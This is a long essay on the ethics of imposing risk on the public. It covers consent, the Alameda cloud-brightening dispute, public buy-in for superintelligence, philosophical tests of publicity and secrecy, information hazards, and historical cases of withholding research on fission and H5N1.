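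Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated conditions. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious stranger relies on it. Political philosophers have imagined more artificial conditions, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Hansson notes that even then, what people would agree to depends on the details. John Harsanyi's choosers assume an equal chance of being anyone and pick the society with the highest expected welfare, while John Rawls's pick the one in which the worst position is as good as possible. Hansson doubts that either exercise helps with actual risks, since real residents know who they are.

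Manson, who writes about consent to organ donation, calls theories that base political authority on hypothetical consent notoriously problematic. In practice, the developer can also be the one who judges what people would consent to. The laboratory's director may sincerely believe that any sensible resident would agree to the risk without ever asking a resident.

A group consents to a risk through a procedure that also binds the members who disagree. Cambridge did this in 1977, when its council allowed recombinant DNA research under the conditions its citizens' board had recommended. Such consent covers only the people over whom the deciding body has authority. The Cambridge council could accept a risk for its own residents but not for those of neighbouring Somerville, although the city boundary would not have contained escaped microbes.

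The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers a related test that does not require anyone's actual consent. On his view, people must be able to justify their conduct to each person it affects, by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person's objection counts separately. Adding up everyone's gains and losses instead can give harsh results. In an example from Hansson's entry, one option exposes a single person to a 90 per cent chance of death, and another exposes each of 100 people to a 1 per cent chance. The first has fewer expected deaths, 0.9 against 1, so anyone who only minimises expected deaths must choose it, even though the person facing the 90 per cent chance could reasonably object.

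The result of Scanlon's test depends on when people state their objections. Before the laboratory opens, each resident faces a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in an accident. If the vaccine would cut her chance of dying from disease by 1 in 10,000, she gains much more than she loses and has little reason to object. A resident who is dying after an accident has a far stronger complaint. But if developers had to answer that complaint without considering how unlikely the accident was, hardly any useful activity would pass the test.

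### Would everyone get a veto?

The same difficulty is much worse for actual consent. If every person at risk had to agree, Hansson writes, any resident could stop anyone else from driving in her town, and people would block one another until society reached a stalemate. If each person in a city of 500,000 had a 99.99 per cent chance of agreeing to the laboratory, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would agree is less than one in a billion trillion (0.9999^500,000). The last person to hold out could also demand an enormous payment, and her refusal would impose a risk on everyone who needed the vaccine, without their consent.

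Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argues that informed consent does not transfer from medicine to engineering projects. A doctor knows who the patient is, but nobody can list everyone whom a reactor might affect, and giving them all a veto is unrealistic. Informed consent also gives people too little influence in one respect. A patient accepts or refuses a treatment that a doctor has proposed, but residents may want a say before the developer has chosen a site and a design.

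The objection rules out requiring drivers or reactor builders to get actual consent from everyone they put at risk. MacLean accepted that actual consent is impossible when a decision affects large numbers of people, and looked instead to what a reasonable person would agree to. But the impossibility of actual consent does not by itself entitle the developer to decide alone.

Drivers can reasonably justify endangering other people by pointing out that those people may drive too. Hansson generalises this into a fair exchange, in which a person may have to accept a risk if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits her. Nozick discusses a similar proposal by the legal scholar Charles Fried, in which everyone gains the right to impose normal risks on others by granting them the same right. Nozick objects that children who die from such risks never get to use that right. The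 exchange is also less convincing for reactors than for cars, because someone who lives near a reactor does not have one of her own. She would need some other benefit, such as cheap electricity, so a developer that keeps the profits while the neighbours bear the danger cannot use this defence.

Compensation can make up for part of the imbalance. Nozick describes two ways to allow a risky activity if the person responsible pays compensation, either only to those who suffer harm or to everyone exposed to the risk. He thinks the second is fairer but enormously cumbersome. Both depend on someone having enough money to pay. The American nuclear insurance law of 1957 provided far less than the official estimate of worst-case damage, so people near reactors bore a risk that nobody had promised to compensate for in full.

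A fair procedure can justify a decision to people who voted against it or got nothing in return. It should at least let them see the evidence, put their objections to someone other than the developer, and appeal. The Cambridge board gave opponents of the research such a hearing, and they won some restrictions even though they lost on the main question.

All these replies are weaker when the possible harm is irreversible or global. Nobody can pay compensation after a catastrophe that ruins them too, move away from a danger that covers the planet, or reverse an extinction by a later vote. These limits are a good reason to demand wider agreement and stronger evidence before taking such risks, but they do not always favour inaction. The people whom climate change will harm did not consent to it either, and some scientists want to study emergency ways of limiting the damage.

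### The cloud test in Alameda

One such idea is marine cloud brightening, which would cool the Earth by spraying sea salt into low clouds over the ocean so that they reflect more sunlight. In spring 2024 a team led by the University of Washington tested a sprayer on the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. The team wanted to measure how large the salt particles were after mixing with the air, up to 200 metres downwind, and did not expect the test to affect the weather (University of Washington, *Governance, Engagement and the CAARE Facility*).

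The researchers sprayed on six days between 26 March and 5 April, for less than three minutes at a time, according to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*. They had not told the city. Officials learned of the test from news reports in early April, according to the City of Alameda's *City responds to questions* (2024). In Begert's *California city votes to block solar geoengineering experiment* (2024), Mayor Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft describes reading in the newspaper about a controversial experiment in the Bay Area and wondering where it was.

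In early May the city ordered the team to stop, saying that the test violated the museum's lease. It had no indication that the spray had threatened anyone's health, and its consultants later found "little to no risk" to residents or wildlife. City staff recommended letting the work continue, perhaps with air monitors (*California City Leaders End Cloud-Brightening Test, Overruling Staff*). But the council unanimously refused, at a meeting that began on 4 June and ran past midnight. The City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) gives the council's reasons: the lack of notice, the failure to approach air and water regulators, the need for more analysis of health effects, and how close the public, especially young people, would be to the test. Council member Malia Vella thought that approving the test after the fact would reward the researchers for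 disclosing nothing.

Sarah Doherty, who directs the programme, had told The New York Times (*Cloud brightening study in California is halted by local officials*) that the team had met every requirement in advance. She told the council that the researchers believed the test complied with regional permit rules and had wrongly assumed that the museum's arrangements with the city covered it.

A year later the dispute grew. *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (Hiar, 2025) drew on more than 400 documents obtained through a public records request. A 2023 research plan, which the team had sent to a charitable foundation with a request for money, described a later test over 3,900 square miles of ocean off North America, Chile or south-central Africa. According to the plan, changes in clouds at that scale would be "readily detectable from space". The large test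 depended on the success of the small one. Michael Brune, an Alameda resident who advised one of the programme's donors and attended a demonstration of the sprayer, had not known about the large test.

The records also show that the team managed what people heard. Before a meeting with museum officials in August 2023, someone on the team texted that it was safest to get help with an air quality review first, "but I'd avoid scaring them overly". That November, a communications strategist told the team not to mention the Alameda study to a visiting reporter from National Public Radio (NPR). NPR later said that the researchers did discuss the study with the reporter, who covered it five months afterwards. In May 2024, one team member suggested paying the museum to stay closed during tests, and another replied that residents might find this even more objectionable.

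Doherty defended the programme in SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda*. She admitted the team had been too cautious and waited too long to inform the public, but denied that it was working toward the large experiment. She said Hiar had confused theoretical descriptions, based on published work, with separate meetings about observing the atmosphere.

The published work weakens the charge of a secret plan, as does the university's page about the Alameda facility, which refers to "our future studies over the open ocean". In 2026 Doherty and three colleagues also published a framework for cloud studies from small to large scale, which the journal editor Barros summarises. Still, a plan attached to a funding request is more than a theoretical description, and a city council that hasn't heard of a test would not search scientific journals for its next stage.

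On the salt spray alone, the researchers had a reasonable case, because the risk was probably too small to need residents' consent. The climate scientist Daniele Visioni told Hiar that even the larger test would be unlikely to alter weather patterns. He also distinguished what the team should have been required to do from what would have been smart to do to gain trust. But the mayor also asked where the technology was leading, and the research plan contained part of the answer.

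Opponents such as Hughes and Rangani described the vote as a decision to deny consent (*City of Alameda Puts a Stop to the University of Washington's Marine Cloud Brightening Experiment*, 2024). The council could deny it because it was the museum's landlord. It could not have consented to the larger test on behalf of people in Chile or southern Africa, and it is unclear whether anyone else could. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) says that no international body is able and willing to oversee such research.

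David Keith, who helped lead a cancelled Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight from the upper atmosphere, argues that scientists would have to give up controversial topics if they needed large-scale consensus to study them. Harvard's experience partly supports him. The university appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019, before any outdoor work. The researchers still called off a test flight in Sweden in 2021 after Indigenous Sami leaders objected, and the project ended in 2024. Talati, who sat on the committee, reports that some scientists now wonder whether they should be less open. She thinks secrecy would provoke an even stronger backlash once discovered. Consultation can also lead to cooperation. Shaun Fitzgerald, who directs a climate research centre at Cambridge, England, told SRM360 that cloud research over the Great Barrier Reef has gone ahead with local and Indigenous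 people taking an active part.

### What would count as public buy-in for superintelligence?

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which many leading AI companies say they want to build within a decade. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement later had more than 50,000 signatories (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter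 #65*).

The second condition would matter even if the first were met. Scientists might agree that they could control a superintelligence, but people might still reject a world where it had made their work worthless. The statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity as well as extinction. These dangers would affect even people who never used the technology, and moving to another city would not protect them.

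The statement does not define buy-in or specify whose agreement counts. An opinion poll is the easiest measure. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own poll found 64 per cent in favour of their position and 5 per cent in favour of the status quo. But people can answer a poll without knowing much about the risk, and they cannot attach conditions to their answer. A poll could therefore more easily show that buy-in is missing than serve as buy-in itself.

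A citizens' assembly would let ordinary people study the evidence first, but 100 people chosen by lot have no authority to accept a danger for everyone else. A legislature or a referendum has more authority to do that. A plausible standard would combine them. An assembly would hear the case for and against a particular system and publish its reasons, and then a legislature or the voters would decide, perhaps by more than a bare majority because the statement calls for "strong" support. The approval would cover that system, under stated safeguards, rather than superintelligence in general.

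Parliament could also set the rules and leave individual cases to a regulator. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments first require companies to give notice of the largest training runs, then ask for risk assessments, and eventually require approval in advance, as they do for some dangerous biological experiments and rocket launches. Belfield also proposes an international agency, which would partly answer the objection that one country cannot consent for the rest. But if every country had to agree, each would have a veto, and states would face Hansson's stalemate.

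Defenders of the AI companies can reply that the public has already consented. Voters elect governments that could ban advanced AI but have chosen to regulate it instead, and no country held a referendum on cars, electricity or the internet. People also pay for AI products and use them at work, which is better evidence of what they want than their answers to polls. On this view, an additional test of public support would let campaigners overrule elections and customers' choices.

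This case is strongest where a legislature has debated a risk and legislated on it. People can consent through their representatives, and most have no time to judge each new model themselves. But representatives need to know what they are approving. Belfield notes that until recently governments learned about new models only when companies announced them or chose to give notice. If VandeHei's account of the National Security Agency is right, American officials now examine some models earlier, but voters cannot hold officials to account for decisions they never hear about. Congress renewed the nuclear insurance law in 1965 without seeing the worst-case figures, so its vote is poor evidence that the public accepted the risk.

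The argument that people consent to a developer's risks by buying its products is weaker. A customer who pays for a chatbot agrees to use it, but she does not agree to the risks of a more powerful system that the company builds with her money. She also cannot agree to those risks for her neighbour. Leaded petrol, for example, sold well even though its exhaust harmed people who had not bought it.

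Another reply is that experts should decide instead. According to Shrader-Frechette's critical review of his book (2003, *Risk and Reason*), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for a large role for technocrats who weigh costs against benefits, because he thinks the alternative is acting in the dark. Experts may well estimate a risk better than the public, and they can calculate whether total benefits exceed total costs. But that calculation does not by itself show that the people who bear the costs have been treated fairly.

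Opponents of a prohibition have a better point about delay, because a ban would also impose losses on people who did not choose them, such as patients whom a superintelligence might have cured. Nozick thought that people who lose something important because of a ban on merely risky conduct may deserve compensation. He gave the example of an epileptic who is forbidden to drive but might never have hurt anyone. But he thought residents owed nothing to a manufacturer whom they stopped from using a very risky process near their homes. Whether an AI developer is more like the driver or the manufacturer depends largely on how great the danger is, which the statement's first condition leaves to scientists to judge.

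## Can a policy be legitimate if its reasons are kept from the public?

Suppose scientists correctly judge that a new technology is safe enough to build. People might still object that they weren't told the reasons for building it. Their complaint is about legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. Even a good decision can lack legitimacy. Philosophers have proposed several versions of the publicity test, which a policy passes if the people in charge could openly state it and their reasons for it.

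### Kant and the surprise raid

Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he held that actions affecting other people's rights "are wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle on which someone acts. Kant reasoned that if announcing a principle would make everyone oppose the ruler and so defeat his purpose, the principle must threaten them with injustice. He gave the example of a large state that plans to annex any small neighbour whose land divides its own. If it announced this plan, the small states would unite against it.

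The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that Kant's test asks only whether a maxim could survive disclosure to an ideal, rational public, so it does not require anyone to disclose anything. Kant also held that a policy that fails the test is unjust, but that passing does not prove a policy just, since a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. His own use of the test shows that it can give bad results. He concluded that rebelling against a tyrant is always wrong, because a people that openly reserved the right to revolt could not set up a real ruler. Yet a tyrant's threat to execute rebels passes the test, because he can make it openly.

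A surprise police raid causes the opposite problem. If the police announced that they would search a gang's warehouse at dawn on Tuesday, the gang would be gone by Monday night. The maxim therefore fails the test, although the raid is not unjust. The police can fix this by stating a more general principle that they can publish without spoiling any raid, for example that they may search without warning when a judge has approved.

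But Kant did not say how general a maxim should be, and almost any policy can pass his test if its author describes it vaguely enough. The encyclopedia gives the example of courts that aim to keep the peace but let people think they aim for justice, because people accept verdicts they believe are just. The courts could not announce this policy, but they could announce a more general one, that officials may let people mistake one legitimate aim for another whenever that works best.

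The philosopher David Luban suggests asking why disclosure would defeat the policy. The defeat counts against the policy only if people would resist at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. Small states have such grounds for resisting annexation, but gangsters have none for fleeing a search. Luban's test gives sensible answers in both cases, but using it requires already knowing which objections are justified, and Kant wanted a test that was easy to apply.

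### Bentham, Rawls and Bok

Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, wanted governments to be open in practice. In *On Publicity*, a chapter of an essay he wrote in 1791 on how parliaments should work, he called secrecy "an instrument of conspiracy" and said it should not be the system of a regular government. As Novak (2025) summarises his view, public debate compels members of parliament to do their duty, which secures the people's trust and their consent to the laws. Bentham answered the objection that the public is too ignorant to judge by arguing that people will judge their rulers anyway, and that secrecy only makes them do it on worse information.

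Bentham accepted exceptions to publicity where it would help an enemy, needlessly hurt innocent people or punish the guilty too severely. He also favoured the secret ballot where an open vote would expose voters to pressure from someone powerful. *Secrecy or Silence with Her Finger on Her Mouth* describes his design for the Sotimion, a residence where unmarried pregnant women could live out of public view. Bentham's rule thus forbids secrecy as a normal way of governing, but it is much less clear about who decides when an exception applies. This matters because an official who wants to hide a mistake can usually claim that disclosing it would help an enemy.

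John Rawls applied publicity to the principles of justice that govern a society's main institutions. Everyone should know these principles, know that the others know them, and so on. This rules out principles that work only while some people don't know them. Rawls also wanted the principles to be clear enough that people could tell what was required of them and whether others were generally complying. G. A. Cohen objected that this demand for clarity is too strict. In wartime Britain, he argued, people expected everyone to "do his bit", and the expectation was fair even though nobody could have said exactly how much sacrifice it required.

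Rawls's condition also does not address most actual secrets. A country could publish its principles of justice and still keep thousands of files closed, and it is unclear what the condition implies for one agency's report. Rawls's separate doctrine of public reason says that people justifying political power should appeal only to reasons that all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse. Critics reply that this encourages insincerity, since someone whose real reasons are unacceptable may offer others she does not believe.

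Sissela Bok's test applies to single decisions. Bok (2006), in *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life*, gives three steps for anyone who thinks a lie would serve a good purpose:

1. Look for another way to achieve the purpose without deception.
2. Set out the moral reasons for the lie, and the arguments against them.
3. Ask how a public of reasonable people would respond to those arguments.

Fullinwider explains in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* that Bok wants people to consult others rather than do all this in their heads. They should ask friends and colleagues, and then "persons of all allegiances", because liars too easily find reasons that seem good to them. People who have been lied to seldom agree with those reasons. One of Bok's examples is a recruiter who invents unflattering rumours about job candidates to see how their referees react. She is proud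 of the method, but has never imagined a rival recruiter using it on her own boss.

The police raid passes Bok's test, since reasonable people would want the police to keep the date secret. Bok does not think that every secret needs a justification, but she holds that an official who withholds what citizens have every right to know deceives them as much as a doctor who hides a cancer diagnosis deceives a patient. This does not settle what citizens have a right to know. The test is also weaker when someone cannot consult others without revealing the secret, because a company director who has to imagine the reasonable public may imagine one that agrees with him.

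### Sidgwick's secret morality

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, argued that an act can be right even if people could not defend it openly. Utilitarians judge an act by its effect on total happiness, which can depend on who hears about it. In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick pointed out that one traveller can safely cross a bridge that would collapse under an army. Likewise, an occasional lie might do good, although general lying would be a disaster. But if everyone agreed that such lies were permissible, people would become less averse to lying, and it might become general. It may therefore be right to do in secret "what it would be wrong to do in the face of the world". Sidgwick added that people who hold this opinion should keep it fairly secret too.

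The same reasoning applies to what people teach. Suppose a utilitarian thinks the well-off should give half their income to the poor. If one person in 100 would agree to give half, while one in five would give 5 per cent, then asking for 5 per cent raises twice as much money, assuming equal incomes. She may do more good by publicly recommending a standard she privately thinks is too low.

Sidgwick called these conclusions paradoxical and hedged them heavily. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that breaking a generally useful rule would do no harm overall. Concealment damages people's habits of truthfulness, and society cannot discourage bad acts that it never hears about. He noticed that when a profession exempts itself from an ordinary moral rule, the exemption usually serves its members' convenience rather than the community's interest.

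Bernard Williams, a British philosopher, called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. He had in mind an elite who know the true principles and manage a population that follows simpler ones, which the elite do not believe. Williams thought a society should aspire to ethical institutions that do not depend on its members misunderstanding how they work. Luban makes the more practical objection that even if only a few people are wise, the leaders may not be among them. Unless the process that selects leaders favours wisdom, they have no reason to think their secret policies are better than what the public would have chosen.

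In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick. They accept that if consequences alone make acts right, some acts will be right only in secret, but they do not think this refutes the theory. A society may do best if its members condemn every act of certain kinds, even the rare ones that are right. Disgust at those rare acts would then be useful, but it would not show that the acts were wrong.

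Their paper also attacked Brad Hooker, who thinks people should follow the set of rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Hooker replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010) and defended the requirement that moral rules be suitable for public acknowledgement. He thinks people must be able to teach the rules to children and use them to justify their conduct to others, which they could not do with a secret permission to lie.

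De Lazari-Radek and Singer make a good case that Sidgwick's view is consistent, and anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to avoid. But they are defending a claim about which acts are right, while Williams's complaint is at least partly about who gets to decide. Even if the governor's secret policy had the best possible consequences, his subjects could still ask what gave him the right to impose it on them.

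### A public rule for keeping secrets

In *Democratic Secrecy*, the American political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) looked for a way to allow some secrets without giving officials that kind of power. He argues that citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they have never heard of, yet officials could not carry out some policies that citizens want, such as surprise raids and undercover police work, if everyone knew the details. His solution is second-order publicity, which allows officials to keep particular facts secret only under a rule that people have debated openly and can openly review.

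Thompson, who developed his views on publicity with the political theorist Amy Gutmann, argues that officials must defend secrecy in a process that is not itself secret, and that citizens, or representatives who answer to them, must be able to challenge the defence. It is not enough that citizens would accept the secrecy if they considered it. The secrecy must also serve democratic government, not merely spare officials from criticism.

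For example, a law might let the police hide the date of a raid until it is over. A judge would see the evidence beforehand, and each year the police would publish how many raids they had made and how many had found nothing. Residents would not learn of a raid in advance, but they could still argue about whether the police raid too many homes.

Sometimes even admitting that a secret exists would reveal it. American agencies sometimes answer a request for a document by refusing to confirm or deny that they have it, which lawyers call a Glomar response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a publicity test can allow this if the public can debate the permissible grounds for refusing and there are procedures to check how those grounds are used. The Atomic Energy Commission could not have met this condition in 1947 because its rule for withholding reports on human experiments was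 itself secret.

Thompson's approach has two weak points. People who debate a secret practice in general terms may approve it without learning a fact that would have changed their minds. Officials can reveal the details afterwards, but by then the harm may be irreversible. Second-order publicity therefore works best for recurring practices, such as police raids, because citizens can review past cases and change the rule before the next one. It is much less reassuring for a single decision that could cause a catastrophe.

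### A developer that calls its product safe

Suppose a company's directors believe that their new product has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe, but tell the public only that it is safe.

The directors could not announce their principle, which is to expose people to a possible catastrophe and call it safe so that nobody stops them. Restating it more generally, as a principle that companies may keep their risk estimates confidential, would not describe what they did, because the company did not stay silent but made a statement that its directors do not believe. Luban's question is easy to answer here too, since the people who would resist are the ones in danger.

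The other tests give the same result. The directors have denied the public the evidence that Bentham thought it needed to judge. A general rule permitting such reassurances would work only if people did not know about it, so it would violate Rawls's condition, if that condition applies to companies at all. The company fails at Bok's first step because it has honest alternatives, such as declining to discuss safety, or admitting the risk and arguing that the product is worth it. It also fails Thompson's test, because no openly debated rule allows a company to call a dangerous product safe.

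Only Sidgwick offers the directors a defence. Suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people, so that a 1 in 100 chance means 10,000 expected deaths, and suppose the product would save 50,000 lives. If the public would reject the product on learning of the risk, a utilitarian might approve of the lie. But this defence depends on the directors' estimate of the risk. If the true chance is 1 in 10, the expected deaths rise to 100,000, twice the number of lives saved, and outsiders cannot correct the estimate because they do not know it exists. The directors also stand to make money from the product, so Sidgwick's remark about convenience applies to them.

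If a hostile country wants to copy the product, the company has a good reason to withhold the designs and any test results that show how to cause the catastrophe. Bentham's exception for enemies covers this secrecy, and a legislature could openly debate a rule that allows it. If merely admitting the danger would reveal to the enemy that a new weapon is possible, the company could refuse to comment. That works only if it also refuses to comment on its harmless products, since otherwise its refusal would reveal the danger.

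The directors may also be thinking that if people knew the risk, they would stop the product, and the hostile country would build it first. That could be a strong argument for going ahead, but the directors can make it in public without helping the enemy. If they hide it only because people might reject it, their policy fails Kant's test.

Protecting trade secrets justifies less secrecy. Competitors could copy a formula or computer code, but they could not make the product from the 1 in 100 risk figure. The company might lose customers if it published the figure, but only because they objected to the danger. If the evidence behind the figure would reveal the design, the company can publish the figure and show the evidence to a regulator in confidence.

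The likelihood of panic is a better reason for secrecy, at least for a short delay. A theatre manager who discovers a fire might say nothing for two minutes while the staff open the exits, so that nobody is crushed. The audience would probably approve of this afterwards, and the theatre could print the rule in its programme. The reason holds only while people would hurt themselves if they knew and could do nothing useful with the information. It does not apply to a company that has known of a risk for months, because people could have used that time to prepare for the danger or try to prevent it.

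Officials who fear panic also tend to underestimate the harm silence does. Bok describes the influenza pandemic of 1918, when President Wilson took almost no public notice of the disease and newspapers, under wartime censorship, told people they need not fear illness if they washed their hands. People lacked guidance and grew sceptical of official statements. Bok thinks thousands of lives might have been saved if critics had been free to challenge the government. Nobody can confirm that number, but people could be expected to lose trust in reassuring official advice when they saw their neighbours dying.

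Each of these three facts can justify silence, but none justifies claiming that the product is safe. A lie may be necessary when silence would reveal the answer, for instance if someone in the theatre asked the manager directly about a fire, but a company that has months to choose its words is rarely in that position.

### Does a company owe what a government owes?

Kant was writing about public law, Bentham about parliaments and Rawls about the main institutions of society. A company might reply that their arguments do not apply to it, because governments tax and imprison people who cannot easily leave, whereas its customers can shop elsewhere. It might add that its owners are entitled to make lawful decisions in private, as churches and families are, and that making every firm defend its plans in public would be intrusive and slow. On this view, the legislature owes the public a justification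 for the laws on dangerous products, and the company only has to obey them. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1970 that a business's sole social responsibility is to increase its profits within the rules of the game. Even he excluded deception and fraud, so his view would not help the directors.

By contrast, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, follows the philosopher Seth Lazar in arguing that AI companies owe people enough explanation for a reasonable person to judge whether the companies' power over them is legitimate. Abiri considers this a kind of public power because the companies influence what people can say and find out, and write the rules that their models follow everywhere. People often cannot tell why a system did something, either because it is too complex or because the company treats its workings as a trade secret. In Abiri's view, companies need not explain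 every output, but could instead publish stable principles, give plain reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and let people contest them.

Abiri uses legitimacy in a sociological sense, in which power is legitimate if the people subject to it widely believe that it is rightful. This differs from the right to decide, because a company could produce that belief with a skilful campaign of the kind Bernays recommended and still have no right to endanger anyone. But one of Abiri's arguments applies to both senses. A company could explain its decisions perfectly and still lack any authorisation from the public. Meta, which owns Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about what users may post and publishes its reasons, rather like a court. Such a board can make the decisions fairer, but it cannot explain why Meta should have this power over public speech at all.

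A baker owes people honest labels but need not explain why she stopped selling rye bread, because her customers can leave. That argument fails for a company that endangers people who never bought anything from it. Its decision binds them much as a law would, and private ownership doesn't reduce the danger, so they have the same reason to demand a justification as they would if a government had imposed the risk.

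A company has, in one respect, a weaker claim to secrecy than an elected government, which can say that the legislature approved its secrecy rules and that voters can remove the people who wrote them. A company's directors write their own confidentiality policy, and the people at risk cannot vote them out. To satisfy Thompson's conditions, a company therefore needs an outside rule, such as a statute, on what it may withhold, and an official or court with the power to inspect what it has withheld. California's Senate Bill 53 supplies part of this, because a legislature debated its rules on what developers may remove from their safety documents. Where no such law exists, a company can still publish its own criteria for secrecy and let an independent outsider check that it follows them. That would at least expose the criteria to criticism, though the people at risk would have no power to change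 them.

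## When is disclosure itself dangerous?

Legislators who let a developer keep dangerous information secret have to decide which information is dangerous. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Correcting a false rumour can limit the harm it does, but that remedy is not available for accurate instructions for a weapon.

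### Four things to disclose

Suppose a locksmith discovers that thieves could open a popular lock without a key. She could disclose:

1. that the danger exists (the lock has a flaw);
2. how large it is (two million front doors have this lock, and a thief would need about a minute);
3. how it works (one part gives way under pressure);
4. how to reproduce it (a drawing of the tool, with instructions).

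Householders can decide whether to fit a bolt if they know that their lock has a flaw and how serious it is. The manufacturer also needs to know how the flaw works in order to design a better lock. Hardly anyone except a thief needs a drawing that shows how to exploit the flaw, although a sceptical manufacturer might want one to check that the locksmith who reported it is right.

A thief who learns only that a lock has a flaw knows to look for it, and a skilled one might work out the rest. Bostrom's categories, listed in *Types of information hazards*, include disclosures that can be dangerous without details. A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon is a data hazard, because the danger comes from specific details. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous enough without them. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent fact or idea, even one that is already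 known.

### When one optimist decides for everyone

Often several people have the same dangerous information, and any one of them can publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that if each of them acts on their own judgement, such information will be published more often than is best, even if they all care only about the common good.

Suppose five locksmiths find the flaw separately. Each estimates how many burglaries publishing the full instructions would prevent, by forcing the manufacturer to act, minus how many it would cause. Their estimates are −300, −200, −100, −50 and +50. The average is −120, so the group expects publication to do harm. Four of them stay silent, but the most optimistic one publishes, and thieves get the instructions despite the others' decision.

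The problem gets worse as more people find out. Suppose publication would do harm, and each locksmith independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it would do good. One locksmith will publish 10 per cent of the time. With five, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, and with 20 it is about 88 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people give weight to the group's judgement instead of acting on their own. If the five locksmiths voted and obeyed the majority, three of them would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is below 1 per cent. But a vote is much less useful if their mistakes are not independent, for example because they all work for the lock's manufacturer.

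The same arithmetic is an argument against secrecy when any one person can block publication. If publishing would do good, and each of five officials has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will block it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many whistleblowers acted against the judgement of everyone around them. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse does not afflict all agents alike. A locksmith who knows that four competent colleagues found the same flaw in a lock and kept quiet can treat their silence as evidence that she is too optimistic about disclosing it. She can't do that if she thinks she is the only one who has found it.

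### The physicists who stopped publishing

In January 1939 German chemists announced results that physicists soon recognised as nuclear fission. If a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction would be possible, and perhaps a bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard therefore wanted his colleagues to keep their findings about these neutrons secret. He persuaded physicists in New York to delay publishing their papers on the subject, although Enrico Fermi disliked the idea.

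In Paris, Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his group's results. He doubted that everyone else would stay silent, and his group was competing with the Americans for credit. It published in March and again in April, and the Americans then published too. Within days of the April paper, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. They might have written anyway, since fission itself was already public. Still, one laboratory had defeated an agreement that several others were willing to keep.

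The scientists had more success after the war began. Although no law required it, American journals sent papers on fission to a committee that the physicist Gregory Breit organised in 1940, and authors agreed to hold back the sensitive ones. The journals could print these after the war with the original date of receipt, so nobody had to give up credit for a discovery.

Fermi's group found that graphite could be used in a reactor but did not publish the measurement, which may have greatly hindered the German nuclear programme. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite and wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable, and the programme came to depend on scarce heavy water from Norway. Historians disagree about how much this delayed the programme, because some German scientists suspected that impurities had spoiled Bothe's test, and the programme had other problems.

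The physicists who stopped publishing their work on fission hid their measurements for longer than they could hide that the work was important. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from American journals, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. Flyorov's letter was not the government's only clue, since Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

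### Two influenza papers

In 2011 two groups of virologists made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. The researchers wanted to find out whether the virus could cause a pandemic and what warning signs health officials should look for in birds.

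Fouchier presented his results at a conference in Malta that September, so other scientists already knew of the danger when the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the two papers. In December the board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce its recommendation. The journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them, but the government had no such system ready.

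In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting a year. In February the World Health Organization convened a small meeting, dominated by influenza specialists, that favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The biosecurity board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and now supported publishing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The board said the revised papers did not appear to offer immediate help to anyone who wanted to misuse them, and that the data could help officials watch for dangerous strains. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June.

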